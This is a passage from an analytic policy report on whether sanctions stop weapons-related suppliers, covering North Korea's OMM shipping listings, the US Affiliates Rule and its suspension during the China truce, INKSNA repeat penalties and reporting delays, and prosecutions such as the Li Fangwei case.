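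The ships kept sailing during this time. The Panel reported that 12 of the 14 had stayed in, visited or come near foreign ports after the listing, and foreign inspectors had boarded six. It knew of no government that had frozen any of them. Mexico was holding the *Mu Du Bong*, but because of environmental damage. It told the Panel it would decide what to do after reading the report.

Renaming alone cannot explain this. The law already covered the new owners if they were acting for OMM, and the Panel had evidence that they were. The officials who inspected the six ships could also have recognized them by their IMO numbers, permanent identifiers that the ships kept when they were renamed. The Panel attributed governments' inaction in general to a lack of will, a lack of technical capacity or gaps in national law. The OMM case is therefore evidence against relying on host states to enforce a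 company-level penalty, as well as against relying on lists of names.

The listing still did North Korea some harm. A Hong Kong shipping firm that had worked with OMM told the Panel it intended to end the relationship, but would not provide documents to prove it. North Korea also stopped registering a large fleet under one company and seemed to be using more foreign-controlled ships. The Panel recommended adding 34 associated companies to OMM's entry.

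In March 2016, 19 months after the Council listed OMM, an annex to resolution 2270 named ships that the company controlled. By June 2017 the committee was publishing each ship's successive names together. A copy of the list from Panama's banking regulator, the Superintendencia de Bancos de Panamá, gives one cargo ship three names, starting with *Ryong Gun Bong* and *Chol Ryong*, all under one IMO number. An official can identify the ship by that number whatever name is on the hull. Trading companies have no equivalent identifier, since a new company gets a new registration number.

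### Monitoring without the Panel

Under a mandate from the Council, the Panel of Experts wrote to companies and governments for explanations and recommended names to the committee. It couldn't force anyone to answer, and several companies never did, but governments sometimes acted on its findings. Singapore, for example, charged a company that had handled payments for OMM. In 2018 the panel's eight members came from the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and South Africa. Russia's expert signed the 2015 report even though it traced Ryonha's KORTEC brand to a Russian company, which made the finding harder for Moscow to dismiss as American propaganda.

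In March 2024 Russia vetoed the Panel's annual renewal, while China abstained, and the Panel ended that April after 15 years. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. North Korea calls the team unlawful.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's findings suggest that listed companies remain active. In October 2025 it reported deep ties between North Korean entities under UN sanctions and the country's hacking operations, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. The team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) covers workers North Korea sends abroad to earn money for the state. The team warned 35 countries before publishing,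 so they could respond or show what they had done. It acknowledges that it cannot independently verify every media report it uses, though it has high confidence in its conclusions.

The team's view is limited, and its estimate of the number of workers ranges from 35,600 to 101,280, according to Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), which reproduces the eleven governments' joint statement. Nearly all of the workers are in China and Russia, which don't belong to the team. Chinese and Russian officials could count them far more accurately than foreign intelligence services can, but have little reason to help.

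The team can publish a new company name, but only the Council or its committee can put it on the UN list, and the committee still needs Russia's consent. According to the joint statement, 15,000 to 30,000 of the workers were in Russia at the end of 2025, some of them building military drones. Moscow seems very unlikely to agree to list the companies that supply the workers. New penalties increasingly come from national governments instead. In late October 2026 the eleven countries and the European Union welcomed recent American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean hacking and labor, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

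### When ownership decides

An ownership rule is meant to cover a listed party's companies, whatever their names, before officials find them. OFAC's 50 percent rule for asset freezes has long worked this way, but the Entity List had no equivalent until September 2025. Before then, according to BIS in the Federal Register (2025), coverage depended on whether a unit was "legally distinct" from the listed firm. A branch in the same country was covered even if it used another name, because it was legally the same company, while a subsidiary with its own legal identity was not covered unless BIS listed it too.

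Suppose the trader in state A and its front company in state C, both on the Entity List, set up a new instruments company. The trader takes 30 percent of the shares, the front company takes 20 percent, and unlisted investors take the rest. Under the old test, the new company could buy American goods on ordinary terms until BIS noticed it and listed it. Under an ownership rule, the two stakes add up to 50 percent, so the company is restricted from the day it opens. If the two owners are subject to different restrictions, the stricter set applies, even if it belongs to the smaller shareholder.

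The rule also applies down a chain of companies. If the instruments company owns half of a second company, the rule covers the second company too, even though the listed parties' combined share of it is only 25 percent. If the listed parties instead owned 29 and 20 percent of the instruments company, their total would be 49 percent and the rule would not apply automatically. BIS could still list the company by name, and it told exporters to treat a listed party's large minority stake as a warning sign.

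National Law Review stresses that the rule depends on ownership, not control. If a listed trader appoints a company's directors but holds few of its shares, the rule does not cover the company. The OMM case suggests this is a serious gap. A Bangkok shipping agency that worked with OMM's ships told the Panel that Thai nationals held all of its shares. The Panel nevertheless concluded that the agency had worked on OMM's behalf, because it employed OMM's representative and gave him a base. OMM had no registered company in most of the countries where it operated, so there were no shares to count.

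Similar arrangements were still common years later. The UN Panel of Experts (2019) investigated overseas joint ventures with North Koreans, some openly registered and others concealed, and found that a number of them kept links to listed entities. An ownership rule would probably catch many of the registered ventures, but it would miss the concealed ones until someone uncovered the real owner. In law, UN sanctions also cover companies that a listed firm controls or that act on its behalf, but applying them requires much more evidence about each company.

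### The Affiliates Rule and the truce with China

BIS adopted its version, known as the Affiliates Rule, on September 29, 2025, effective that day. BIS said that listed firms could evade restrictions by creating new companies, and that it had spent considerable effort listing these one at a time. The rule moved much of that work to exporters, who became responsible for finding out who owned their customers. BIS, like OFAC, could hold them liable for an honest mistake. An exporter that knew a listed party owned part of a customer but could not find out how much had to determine the size of the stake, obtain a license or find an exemption that applied.

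BIS argued that the new duty should be easier to meet because companies already did these ownership checks for OFAC. That is a fair point for banks and large exporters, but less persuasive for a small parts maker whose customer is a private company in a country with no public shareholder register. BIS conceded that compliance would take more time where ownership information was scarce.

China was the country most affected, because so many listed companies are there. In October 2025 it broadened its controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. One new measure, Announcement 61, applied Chinese controls abroad and contained an ownership rule much like the American one. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed to a truce.

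Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) reports that China suspended six announcements from November 7, which covered certain rare earths, lithium battery materials and rare earth equipment, along with Announcement 61's ownership rule. China also paused its December 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10. Neither government repealed its rules. BIS could still add any company to the Entity List by name, and China kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users.

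In late September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last another two months. BIS formally extended the suspension on November 9, the day it was due to end, and the rule is now set to return on January 10, 2027. BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension beyond continuing the earlier pause, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China has extended its pause on the gallium and germanium ban to January 27, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The truce may not last, since Washington announced plans in late November for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

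Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, a company-level penalty, under pressure from a home state, China. The suspension applies everywhere, so a listed trader in Turkey or the Emirates benefits from a bargain over Chinese minerals. Few other home states could have obtained this, because few control materials that American industry needs so badly. The bargain did not cover OFAC's ownership rule. A supplier under an OFAC freeze therefore cannot escape it through a company it openly owns, while a supplier that is only on the Entity List can use such a company to avoid the list's restrictions until January.

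### Measuring how long a listing holds

Suppose a listed business needs *t* months to resume trade under a new name, and officials then need *d* months to list that name. If this cycle repeats, the business is out of trade for *t* / (*t* + *d*) of the time, or one sixth if *t* is two months and *d* is ten. An ownership rule cuts *d* to zero for any successor that the listed firm openly owns. The firm then has to hide who owns the successor, which may also lengthen *t*. OMM's ships kept visiting foreign ports, so *t* was close to zero for them, and the Council took 19 months to name ships.

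Three North Korean cases cannot give a typical value for either number. Investigators chose them because evasion had come to light, so the cases exclude firms that closed quietly after a listing. The Panel found no activity by Leader (Hong Kong) International after January 2013, when the Council listed it for arranging shipments for KOMID. Leader may have stopped, or its owners may have continued under a name that nobody has connected to it. Timofeev's 976 companies are a much larger group, but his figures show when Washington listed them, not whether or when the people behind them started selling again.

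A better study would take every supplier listed in a given period and record when the same people, addresses or equipment next appeared in a shipment. It would include firms that never reappeared and count each as stopped for as long as researchers had watched it. It would also need a comparison group of similar unlisted firms, because small trading firms often close for ordinary reasons. If most listed businesses resumed within weeks, listing would restrict little more than the use of a company name. If they took years, company-level penalties would look much more effective than the North Korean cases suggest.

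The Affiliates Rule could have been a useful test, but it was in force for only six weeks, and a temporary license allowed some dealings with affected companies throughout. Comparing firms under an OFAC freeze with firms that are only on the Entity List would help somewhat, though a freeze also does more damage in other ways. Ships would be the easiest place to start because their identification numbers don't change. For trading companies, researchers would need customs and shareholder records, which the home and host states mostly hold.

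## Have US sanctions stopped repeat offenders?

The State Department publishes the name of each party it penalizes under INKSNA, the US law on suppliers to Iran, North Korea and Syria. A few companies appeared in its notices year after year under the same names. Their record gives some public evidence on whether penalizing a company makes it stop.

### From intelligence report to penalty

The *Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* began in 2000 as a law on Iran, and Congress added Syria in 2005 and North Korea in 2006. It covers sales to those countries and purchases from them. Every six months, the president must send two congressional committees a report naming every foreign person, including companies, about whom there is "credible information" of such a transfer. The president has delegated the reports to the State Department.

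The law covers goods on five international control lists and unlisted goods that could contribute materially to a missile or to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, according to the U.S. State Department's *Imposition of Nonproliferation Measures Against Foreign Persons* (2026). The United States can therefore penalize a seller for supplying an accelerometer slightly too crude to be on any list.

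GAO's *Iran Sanctions* (2007) explains how officials decide whom to penalize. Every six months they assess as many as 60,000 intelligence reports to find transfers worth reviewing. A group from several agencies then considers whether each party belongs in a classified report to Congress, whether an exemption applies, whether to ask the company for its account, and whether to penalize it. The Deputy Secretary of State makes the final decision. State can impose the penalties and publish the names only after it sends Congress the report.

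A penalized trader loses US government contracts, assistance, arms sales and export licenses, including licenses it already holds, usually for two years. It can still buy American goods that need no license, which an Entity List entry would usually prevent, and its bank accounts stay open.

State can also report a party without penalizing it. It has done so when the home government had prosecuted or punished the company, so in practice an INKSNA penalty can depend on whether that government acts. State may also withhold a penalty when publishing the company's name would reveal how the United States learned of the sale.

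### Stronger laws, used less

Other US laws can do more damage to a supplier, but they are harder to use. The Iran-Iraq Arms Nonproliferation Act of 1992 covers advanced conventional weapons and allows penalties on both companies and governments, including cutting off US aid to governments. It applies only to those who contributed "knowingly and materially" to the weapons buildup. State imposed penalties under it 12 times in 2002 and 2003 and then stopped, mainly because officials found that standard hard to prove. GAO mentions no government among those penalized. The missile sanctions laws can penalize much of a government's related industry, for example through the wider import ban that the Bush administration waived in the NORINCO case.

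A company sanctioned under INKSNA can wait out the two-year limit. The asset freeze under Executive Order 13382, which OFAC used against Great Wall, lasts until OFAC removes the company from its list, so the company has a reason to show that it has changed.

Through 2007, the government used the order's freeze mostly on Iran's own organizations and the milder INKSNA mostly on the companies that supplied them. By October 25, 2007, it had named 70 parties under the order, 53 of them tied to Iranian proliferation. Forty-eight of those 53 were Iranian entities or overseas subsidiaries of Iranian banks, four were Chinese and one was American. By the end of that year, the State Department had penalized Chinese parties 52 times under INKSNA for dealings with Iran.

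### The count, and one list worked through

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Imposes Iran-Related Sanctions* reported in December 2004 that the Bush administration had imposed more than 100 proliferation sanctions in less than four years, compared with 70 in eight years under Clinton. The rate rose from about nine a year to more than 25, but this doesn't show that suppliers were behaving worse. About half of the Bush total came under the new law, which was in force for less than a year under Clinton and requires only credible information.

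GAO counted 111 penalties under the law in Iran-related cases by late 2007. China accounted for 52, followed by North Korea with nine, Syria with eight and Russia with seven. GAO found that over 30 percent of the cases involved parties that State had penalized more than once. State had penalized some of these parties, mostly Chinese, three or more times.

The U.S. State Department's *Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000*, a list of penalties from January 2001 to July 2006, allows a more exact calculation. It has 81 entries. If close variants of a name count as one company, such as Zibo Chemical Equipment Plant and Zibo Chemet Equipment, the entries cover 51 parties. Fourteen of the 51 appear more than once. The eight that appear at least three times are:

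| Party | Penalties | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changgwang Sinyong (North Korea) | 6 | January 2001 | November 2004 |
| NORINCO (China) | 5 | June 2003 | December 2005 |
| Zibo Chemical Equipment (China) | 5 | May 2002 | December 2005 |
| Q.C. Chen (China) | 4 | January 2002 | December 2004 |
| CATIC (China) | 3 | May 2002 | December 2005 |
| CPMIEC (China) | 3 | May 2002 | April 2004 |
| Liyang Yunlong (China) | 3 | January 2002 | June 2003 |
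| Wha Cheong Tai (China) | 3 | May 2002 | December 2004 |

The repeat rate ranges from 27 to 54 percent depending on how it is calculated, so defenders and critics of the law can both cite accurate figures. State penalized 14 of 51 parties (27 percent) more than once. Thirty of the 81 penalties (37 percent) fell on a party that State had already penalized. Including those parties' first penalties raises the count to 44 (54 percent).

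The first figure is also somewhat low because some parties had little time to be penalized again before the list ends in July 2006. Seven were first penalized that month, and five in December 2005. Of the 39 parties first penalized by the end of 2004, 14 (36 percent) were penalized again.

### What a second penalty proves

In 26 of the 30 cases of repeat penalties, the party was still serving an earlier penalty under the same law. State penalized Zibo five times, keeping the company under penalty continuously from May 2002 to December 2007. A State official told GAO that repeat penalties resulted from new proliferation activity, and this looks like plain defiance.

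A repeat penalty may not reflect a new sale. State publishes the date of the penalty but not the date of the sale. On November 24, 2004, it penalized Q.C. Chen and Wha Cheong Tai, and on December 27 it penalized both again. They could have made new sales to Iran in those 33 days, but State was more likely still working through older cases. By "new" activity, the official could have meant a sale that State had not punished before, even if it took place before the first penalty.

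The 37 parties that appear only once are harder still to interpret. Some may have stopped selling because of the penalty, but others may have closed, hidden their later sales better, or made only one sale. Changgwang Sinyong, the North Korean company at the top of the table, shows that a name's disappearance does not always mean the penalty worked. It has six penalties on this list, and Arms Control Today counted nine in four years because other US laws also applied to it. The company does not appear again after November 2004, but the UN sanctions list gives Changgwang Sinyong as another name for KOMID, an arms trader that State penalized under INKSNA in July 2006 and the Security Council's committee listed in 2009.

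How State chooses which companies to name also affects the rate. If a government prosecutes its exporter, State may leave the exporter's name out, so the published list overrepresents companies whose governments did nothing. Twelve of the 14 repeat parties were Chinese. That may be because Chinese companies were the most persistent, because Beijing punished fewer of them, or because American intelligence watched them more closely.

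The State Department penalized at least a quarter of the listed parties a second time, so a first penalty under this law did not reliably end the trade or the accusations. The list does not show whether the law worked on the rest.

### Companies with nothing to lose

The simplest explanation for the repeat offenses is that the penalty hurt these companies little, since sanctioned companies rarely do business with the US government, as Arms Control Today pointed out. State Department officials conceded to GAO that the penalties may have limited relevance for the parties that receive them, and that repeat cases may illustrate this. They added that the department must apply the penalties Congress wrote into the law, whether or not they matter to the company.

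State officials told GAO that they generally do not consider heavier measures for a party they have already penalized, though other US laws sometimes apply. A repeat penalty therefore usually imposes the same restrictions with a later end date.

Washington imposed a heavier penalty, an asset freeze, on a few companies. The four Chinese companies whose assets OFAC froze in June 2006 had all appeared on the INKSNA list first. Three of them had appeared more than once, and one, Great Wall, reformed after the freeze. But the number of earlier penalties did not determine which companies had their assets frozen. OFAC froze the assets of Beijing Alite, which State had penalized once under INKSNA, but not those of Zibo and NORINCO, which had five penalties each. A supplier could not have learned from these cases that a third or fourth sale would bring a freeze.

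The 2026 notices follow the same pattern. On January 22, State penalized six parties, including companies in China, Lebanon, South Korea and the Emirates and a foreign affairs bureau of a North Korean weapons research academy. The notice extends to any "successor, sub-unit, or subsidiary" of the organizations, which should cover some companies operating under new names, though officials would still have to identify them. None of the six appears on the 2001 to 2006 list, but this doesn't show that the parties on that list reformed, because a small trading company may not last twenty years.

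A second round of sanctions took effect on July 24 and covered nine organizations and 13 people, according to 24.KG's *Запрет на госзакупки* (2026), a Kyrgyz news report. One of the companies was a Chinese maker of carbon fiber products. The Russian targets included the Defense Ministry's missile and artillery directorate and the entire Russian Ground Forces, according to Zadorozhnyy's *US hits Russian military entities, citizens with sanctions*. The United States does not sell arms to the Russian army or buy from it, so a ban on doing so can only be symbolic. The sanctions could hurt the carbon fiber company if it depends on licensed American goods, but nothing in the announcement shows that it does.

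State also did not specify what each party had done, according to Інше ТВ's *США ввели санкції проти росіянців* (2026), a Ukrainian report that counts 21 parties instead of 22. Without that information, other exporters can't tell what kind of sale led to the penalty, and outsiders can't tell whether the offense was new or old.

### Penalties that arrive three years late

INKSNA required State to report to Congress twice a year. From 2001 to 2006, State imposed penalties on 11 dates, about seven months apart on average. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2015) found that State had sent Congress six of the 18 reports required since 2006, at irregular intervals averaging 16 months. The December 2014 report came 22 months after the previous one and covered transfers that State had first learned of in 2011.

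Much of the delay arose because State grouped cases by calendar year and sent no report until it had settled every case in the group, so one difficult case could hold up all the others. Each December officials started on a new year's cases whether or not they had finished the old ones, and in late 2014 they were working on three years of cases at once. Officials told GAO that grouping cases by year avoided confusion among the agencies, and that negotiations and relations with other countries could also cause delay.

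Thomas Melito, who directed GAO's work on sanctions, told a House subcommittee that the law calls for a decision six to 12 months after State first has credible information. Decisions on the 23 parties penalized in December 2014 took 36 to 48 months (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *The Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act*, hearing record, 2015).

A late penalty is a weaker threat mainly because the trader can keep shipping in the meantime. If the trader in state A ships accelerometers every three months and will stop only when penalized, a wait of six to 12 months allows two to four more shipments, while a wait of 36 to 48 months allows 12 to 16. The trader's bank and customers may go on dealing with it in good faith all that time, because State has not yet published its name. By the time the name appears, the trader may have closed the company. The tendency to care less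 about distant losses matters less, since a trader who discounts the future at 10 percent a year would still feel a penalty three and a half years away at about 70 percent of its full weight.

Delay also makes the repeat rate less useful. State reported on 2010 transfers in early 2013 and on 2011 transfers in December 2014. A company that made one sale in each of those years and then stopped could have received two penalties. It would count as a repeat offender even though it made no sales after its first penalty.

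At the 2015 hearing, Representative Ted Deutch said that 17 of 82 sanctioned parties had been penalized more than once, and asked whether the delays were letting them continue. That is 21 percent, compared with 27 percent in the earlier list. The drop is weak evidence of improvement, because the State Department has fewer chances to name a company twice when it reports less often.

The subcommittee's chair, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, accused the Obama administration of holding back penalties to protect its nuclear talks with Iran. The 2011 report had sat on the Deputy Secretary's desk for more than a year, during which the administration reached an interim nuclear agreement with Iran. The timing and the officials' own remarks about negotiations give her accusation some support. But State had been late for years before that agreement, and its previous report had come out 26 months after the end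 of the year it covered. Politics may therefore have lengthened the delay to the 2011 report, but it cannot account for the whole backlog.

State accepted GAO's recommendation to speed up its reports, but objected that the deadlines were tight, that the range of reportable activity had grown and that careful vetting took time. GAO replied that the law's scope had not changed since 2006, and that State could set aside the hard cases and report the rest. State later combined some decisions, but as of GAO's 2017 review, its latest report covered 2014. State released the report on 2016 in May 2019, more than two years after that year ended, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

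Executive orders on proliferation had no such backlog. Between January 2016 and September 2017, State and Treasury used one of them to designate 33 entities and 25 people over Iran's missile program. The two INKSNA reports from those months covered 2013 and 2014, and each led to penalties on 11 parties over Iranian missiles. Under the orders, the government can act without first sending Congress a report on the case, so part of INKSNA's delay comes from the law itself.

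### State's defense and how to test it

State officials have defended these sanctions mostly for reasons other than the harm to the company. They told GAO in 2007 that the penalties make American concerns clear to the world, give diplomats something to raise with companies and governments, and may deter others who see the names published. They also knew of companies that had stopped after a penalty. In 2015 they said that the threat alone can deter a sale. These claims are plausible, and some fit Miller's argument that the best results of sanctions never appear in a list of penalties. But publishing a name can't warn others until State does it, so a three-year delay weakens the defense based on publicity.

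The officials had only anecdotal knowledge of companies that stopped. GAO found that State had never systematically reviewed whether penalized parties ended their dealings with Iran, and the law does not require such a review. Critics also rely on anecdotes, in their case about companies that offended again. A company penalized five times in a row seems to support putting pressure on its government instead, as Milhollin and Motz had wanted, but it equally supports a heavier penalty on the company.

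State already has much of the information needed to determine whether sanctions stop repeat offenders. In its reports to Congress, it must name every party with a reportable transfer and explain each decision not to impose a penalty. Researchers with access to the reports could compare the parties State penalized in a given year with those it reported but did not penalize, and count how many of each appeared in later reports. Suppose 30 of 100 penalized companies made another sale within three years, compared with 60 of 100 that State had spared to protect an intelligence source. That would be good evidence that the penalty works, because the reason for sparing the second group had little to do with how those companies were likely to behave. If 30 in each group sold again, the penalty probably adds nothing.

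A third group would be the companies that the State Department did not sanction because their own governments had prosecuted them. If they reoffended least often, prosecution at home would look more useful than a US penalty, although these companies may also have been the easiest to catch.

The comparison would need the other names each company has used and the date of each sale, so that an old offense is not counted as a new one. The December 2014 report led to only 23 penalties, so researchers would have to combine many years. They would also miss any company that kept offending after a penalty but hid it better. GAO suggested in 2007 that Congress consider requiring the National Security Council to collect sanctions data and assess the overall effect of the Iran sanctions.

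## What do criminal charges against agents and executives add?

A supplier can replace a listed company with a new one, but a criminal charge can name the supplier himself. The UN experts on North Korea found that the people who run shell companies outlast them, so a measure against the person should last longer than one against the company. A charge also carries the risk of prison, which a supplier with no American property or customers may fear more than an asset freeze, though he can be imprisoned only if he is arrested.

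### How a charge differs from a listing

BIS needs only reasonable cause to list a company, but prosecutors must prove its owner guilty beyond a reasonable doubt with evidence they can show in court. For sanctions violations, they must also prove that the owner acted willfully.

The agencies with the best evidence may refuse to release it. Germany prosecuted Gotthard Lerch, a Swiss supplier in the A. Q. Khan network, after Switzerland extradited him in 2004. According to *The Long Arm* (2019), a Harvard Belfer Center study of how the United States pursues weapons suppliers abroad, German prosecutors had to drop serious charges because the CIA and British intelligence would not share what they knew. In 2008 they settled for lesser export violations.

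A US charge also needs a link to the United States, such as American goods or a payment through an American bank. If the trader in state A sells locally made accelerometers for euros, American prosecutors may have nothing to charge him with, but OFAC can still list him.

Once prosecutors have an indictment, they can ask INTERPOL, the international police organization, to circulate a Red Notice, the nearest thing to an international arrest warrant. The United States can limit which governments see the notice, so that an unfriendly one does not warn the suspect. If each trip abroad carried a 5 percent risk of arrest, the total risk over ten trips would be about 40 percent. A supplier can avoid that risk by staying home, but he gives up trade fairs and visits to customers.

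An arrest abroad leads to an American trial only if the arresting state agrees to extradite. The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, but most require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Many American sanctions cases rest on a law that lets the president declare an emergency and forbid certain transactions, and few other countries have an equivalent. The treaty with Australia did not cover the charges against David Levick, whom the United States accused of sending American goods to Iran. Singapore's treaty dates from 1935, before nuclear weapons existed. Prosecutors therefore often add charges such as conspiracy or falsifying documents, which a foreign court is more likely to recognize.

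Prosecutors can take a suspect's money without arresting him. Suppose the trader keeps $1 million in a bank in state C that clears its dollars through an account in New York. Since 2001, American law has treated his deposit as if it were in the New York account. With a warrant based on probable cause, the government can take $1 million from that account, and the bank bears the loss unless it recovers the money from the trader. To keep the money, prosecutors must show in a civil case that it was more likely than not connected to a crime.

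### Li Fangwei

The United States has used all of these tools against Li Fangwei, a Chinese metals trader who called himself Karl Lee. His company, LIMMT, opened in 1998 in the port city of Dalian, with his father as its chief executive on paper. *The Chinese Phantom*, a book by German journalists (Giesen, Grüll and colleagues, 2023), recounts that US agents intercepted a cargo of LIMMT's graphite in a South Korean port on its way to Iran. The State Department penalized LIMMT shortly afterward, on September 23, 2004. OFAC froze the company's assets in June 2006, the same day it froze Great Wall's.

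Great Wall had reformed, but Li took LIMMT off the company register and told customers that the business was now called Sino Metallurgy & Minmetals Industry, with the same factory and staff. His mother was the main shareholder. The freeze hurt him because American banks stopped many of his payments, including some for harmless sales to countries other than Iran. But the banks searched for particular names and account numbers. When a South African customer used the new company name with LIMMT's old account number, Li sent angry emails until the customer corrected the number. The $65,560 payment then went through, with Citibank in New York as an intermediary.

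In about 2005 Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, sent prosecutors to Israel, where the Mossad intelligence service gave them leads on Iran's suppliers. They came back with Li's email addresses. He was using Hotmail and Yahoo, both American services, so a New York judge could authorize a search. The prosecutors found thousands of messages, with invoices and payment orders, which became the evidence against him. In one from September 2007, Li warned a buyer owned by Iran's defense ministry not to pay into the account on his invoices, because Washington might have blacklisted it.

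On April 7, 2009, Morgenthau announced 118 charges against Li, mainly for using false names to get payments through New York banks. The prosecutors said he had sold the Iranian military hundreds of tons of material, including 15 tons of an aluminum alloy used almost only in long-range missiles. OFAC added Li himself to its list that day. Li told the Wall Street Journal it was all a misunderstanding. Morgenthau said he would request extradition, although he knew China does not hand over its citizens. He wanted to draw attention to what Li was doing.

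Five years later, federal prosecutors charged Li with seven offenses, including money laundering, bank fraud and sanctions violations, most of which carry up to 20 years in prison. According to the U.S. Justice Department, he had used front companies for more than 165 U.S. dollar transactions worth about $8.5 million since 2006. Many of these companies used LIMMT's address or a close variant. The government seized $6,895,000 from the American accounts of the foreign banks that held his money, without accusing the banks of wrongdoing. The Justice Department also announced that OFAC had listed eight more of his front companies and that the Commerce Department had put nine of his suppliers on the Entity List. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, the first time it had used that reward program against a weapons supplier.

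China's Foreign Ministry rejected the charges on April 30, 2014, and suggested that they would harm cooperation on nonproliferation. In *Karl Lee, where is he now?*, Liu (2018) used Chinese court records and trade data to show that Li, his family and his associates were still exporting dual-use goods to Iran and nearby countries. Li was advertising for export specialists that year.

Chinese authorities may have arrested Li in 2019. The evidence, from a German documentary released in 2023, is circumstantial. Li's older brother told undercover reporters that he could not reach him, and a neighbor said he was in jail. Someone edited Li's Chinese Wikipedia page to mention an arrest, and the edit disappeared about 30 minutes later. American officials who used to speak about him had stopped doing so. Lawfare's *Can the US Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?* describes his imprisonment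 as likely part of a secret deal between Washington and Beijing. Neither government confirms an arrest in these accounts.

His network seems to have outlasted him. In *Karl Lee's Network Lives On*, an Iran Watch analysis, Krzyzaniak (2023) concludes that Sinotech Dalian, a graphite company that OFAC listed in 2014, was probably still operating. The film crew found rusted machinery and no workers there in August 2021, but a satellite image from that October shows a truck at the warehouse, and company records from 2023 list at least eight employees. Li's younger brother, who owns 76 percent of the company, reportedly said it was still running.

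In May 2023 American prosecutors unsealed charges against Xiangjiang Qiao, an employee of Sinotech Dalian. They accuse him of using the company between March 2019 and September 2022 to sell Iran a dense graphite suited to rocket nozzles. The U.S. Justice Department calls the customer a "purported Iranian entity", so the buyer may not have been what it claimed. The charge alone does not show that graphite reached Iran. Qiao was still at large in July 2023.

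### Judging the case against Li

Judged only by whether the supplier stopped selling, the charges failed for at least nine years. If Li did stop in 2019, it was probably because China jailed him. It is unclear whether the American charges played any part in that, since China may have jailed him for an unrelated offense.

The seizure is easier to credit with an effect, since it took about four fifths of the value of the dollar transactions prosecutors had identified, probably more than Li's profit on them. But it did not require a criminal charge, because prosecutors can bring a civil forfeiture case alone. Export Law Blog asked at the time whether prosecuting Li was fruitful or even necessary, given the seizures and new listings. However, OFAC added its eight new names using information from the criminal investigation, so the charges and the listings were not entirely separate.

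Iran continued to receive supplies. Giesen and colleagues credit Li with part of the improvement in Iranian missiles, which were accurate enough by January 2020 to hit an American base in Iraq.

There is also little sign that the case changed China's export controls. In 2019 the Belfer Center said China had extensive export laws but was short of resources and direction for enforcing them. A secret arrest would have stopped one man without warning anyone else.

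### Suspects who could be reached

U.S. authorities could not arrest Li while he stayed in China. Another Chinese middleman, Sihai Cheng, received a nine-year sentence in the United States for helping an Iranian buyer, Seyed Jamili, obtain more than 1,000 pressure transducers, which measure gas pressure in centrifuges. U.S. authorities also could not arrest Dindar, an Iranian who had run a purchasing company in Xi'an, until he left China. Panama extradited him to face charges in Seattle that he had bought American sonar parts for Iran, according to Iran Watch's *Iranian citizen extradited from Panama to U.S. on indictment in Seattle*.

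Investigators sometimes trick suspects into traveling to a place where they can be arrested. In 2011 Fuyi Sun, who wanted American carbon fiber for China, contacted a fake aerospace company that the FBI had set up to catch such buyers. He broke off contact because he suspected the FBI was watching, but resumed it four years later. In 2016 he flew to the United States, paid undercover agents $25,000 in cash, and explained how he would disguise the shipment, and they arrested him.

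Arrests abroad have often not led to extradition. In 2006 Thailand arrested Jamshid Ghassemi, an Iranian air force official, for trying to buy accelerometers for missile guidance. His lawyers argued that the American extradition papers had arrived late, that he would face torture, and that the extradition treaty exempted military offenses. Thailand refused to extradite him and released him in September 2008. Hong Kong arrested Yousef Boushvash in 2007 over parts for fighter aircraft, but released him after Beijing told it not to extradite him, and he disappeared.

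British officials approved the extradition of Nosratollah Tajik, a former Iranian ambassador, in 2007, but Washington reportedly did not respond until 2011. He won his appeal in 2012 because of the delay. Britain had worried that Iran would retaliate against British diplomats in Tehran. An extraditing state may therefore run a serious risk on behalf of another country's prosecutors.

### Dandong Hongxiang's bank accounts

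When suspects stay in their home country, prosecutors may be able to reach only their money. In September 2016 they moved against Dandong Hongxiang, a Chinese trading company. A criminal complaint accused its head, Ma Xiaohong, and her top executives of setting up at least 22 front companies to keep a sanctioned North Korean bank supplied with dollars. In a related civil case, prosecutors seized $74 million tied to 25 of the company's accounts, more than ten times what they had taken from Li.

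Some of these accounts were at China's largest banks, including the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. Forfeiture let Washington take a customer's money without sanctioning the bank. But by early 2019 prosecutors had reached money held abroad in this way only four times, partly because they feared damaging relations with the countries where the banks were.

They have also sought court orders to freeze payments that have not yet been made. In May 2017 a federal court ordered a financial institution to watch for payments involving another Chinese company, Dandong Zhicheng, and freeze any that arrived over the next 14 days. Such orders are rare because banks and investigators must guess where and when the money will move.

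### The warning about overuse

Aaron Arnold and Daniel Salisbury based the Belfer Center study on interviews with current and former officials, court records and published case material. Arnold knew Li's case from his earlier work as an FBI analyst. He was also a source for *The Chinese Phantom*, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The study has no count of the foreign suppliers the United States has charged, arrested or convicted, so it cannot give a success rate.

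One study found that prosecutions can disrupt a procurement network but seem to have deterred few buyers and middlemen abroad. One reason is that a case often reaches only part of a network. In 2012 prosecutors charged Nicholas Kaiga, a Belgian who had conspired to send American aluminum tubes to Iran. His Iranian partner, who controlled front companies in the Emirates and Malaysia, remained out of prosecutors' reach and could have found someone to replace him.

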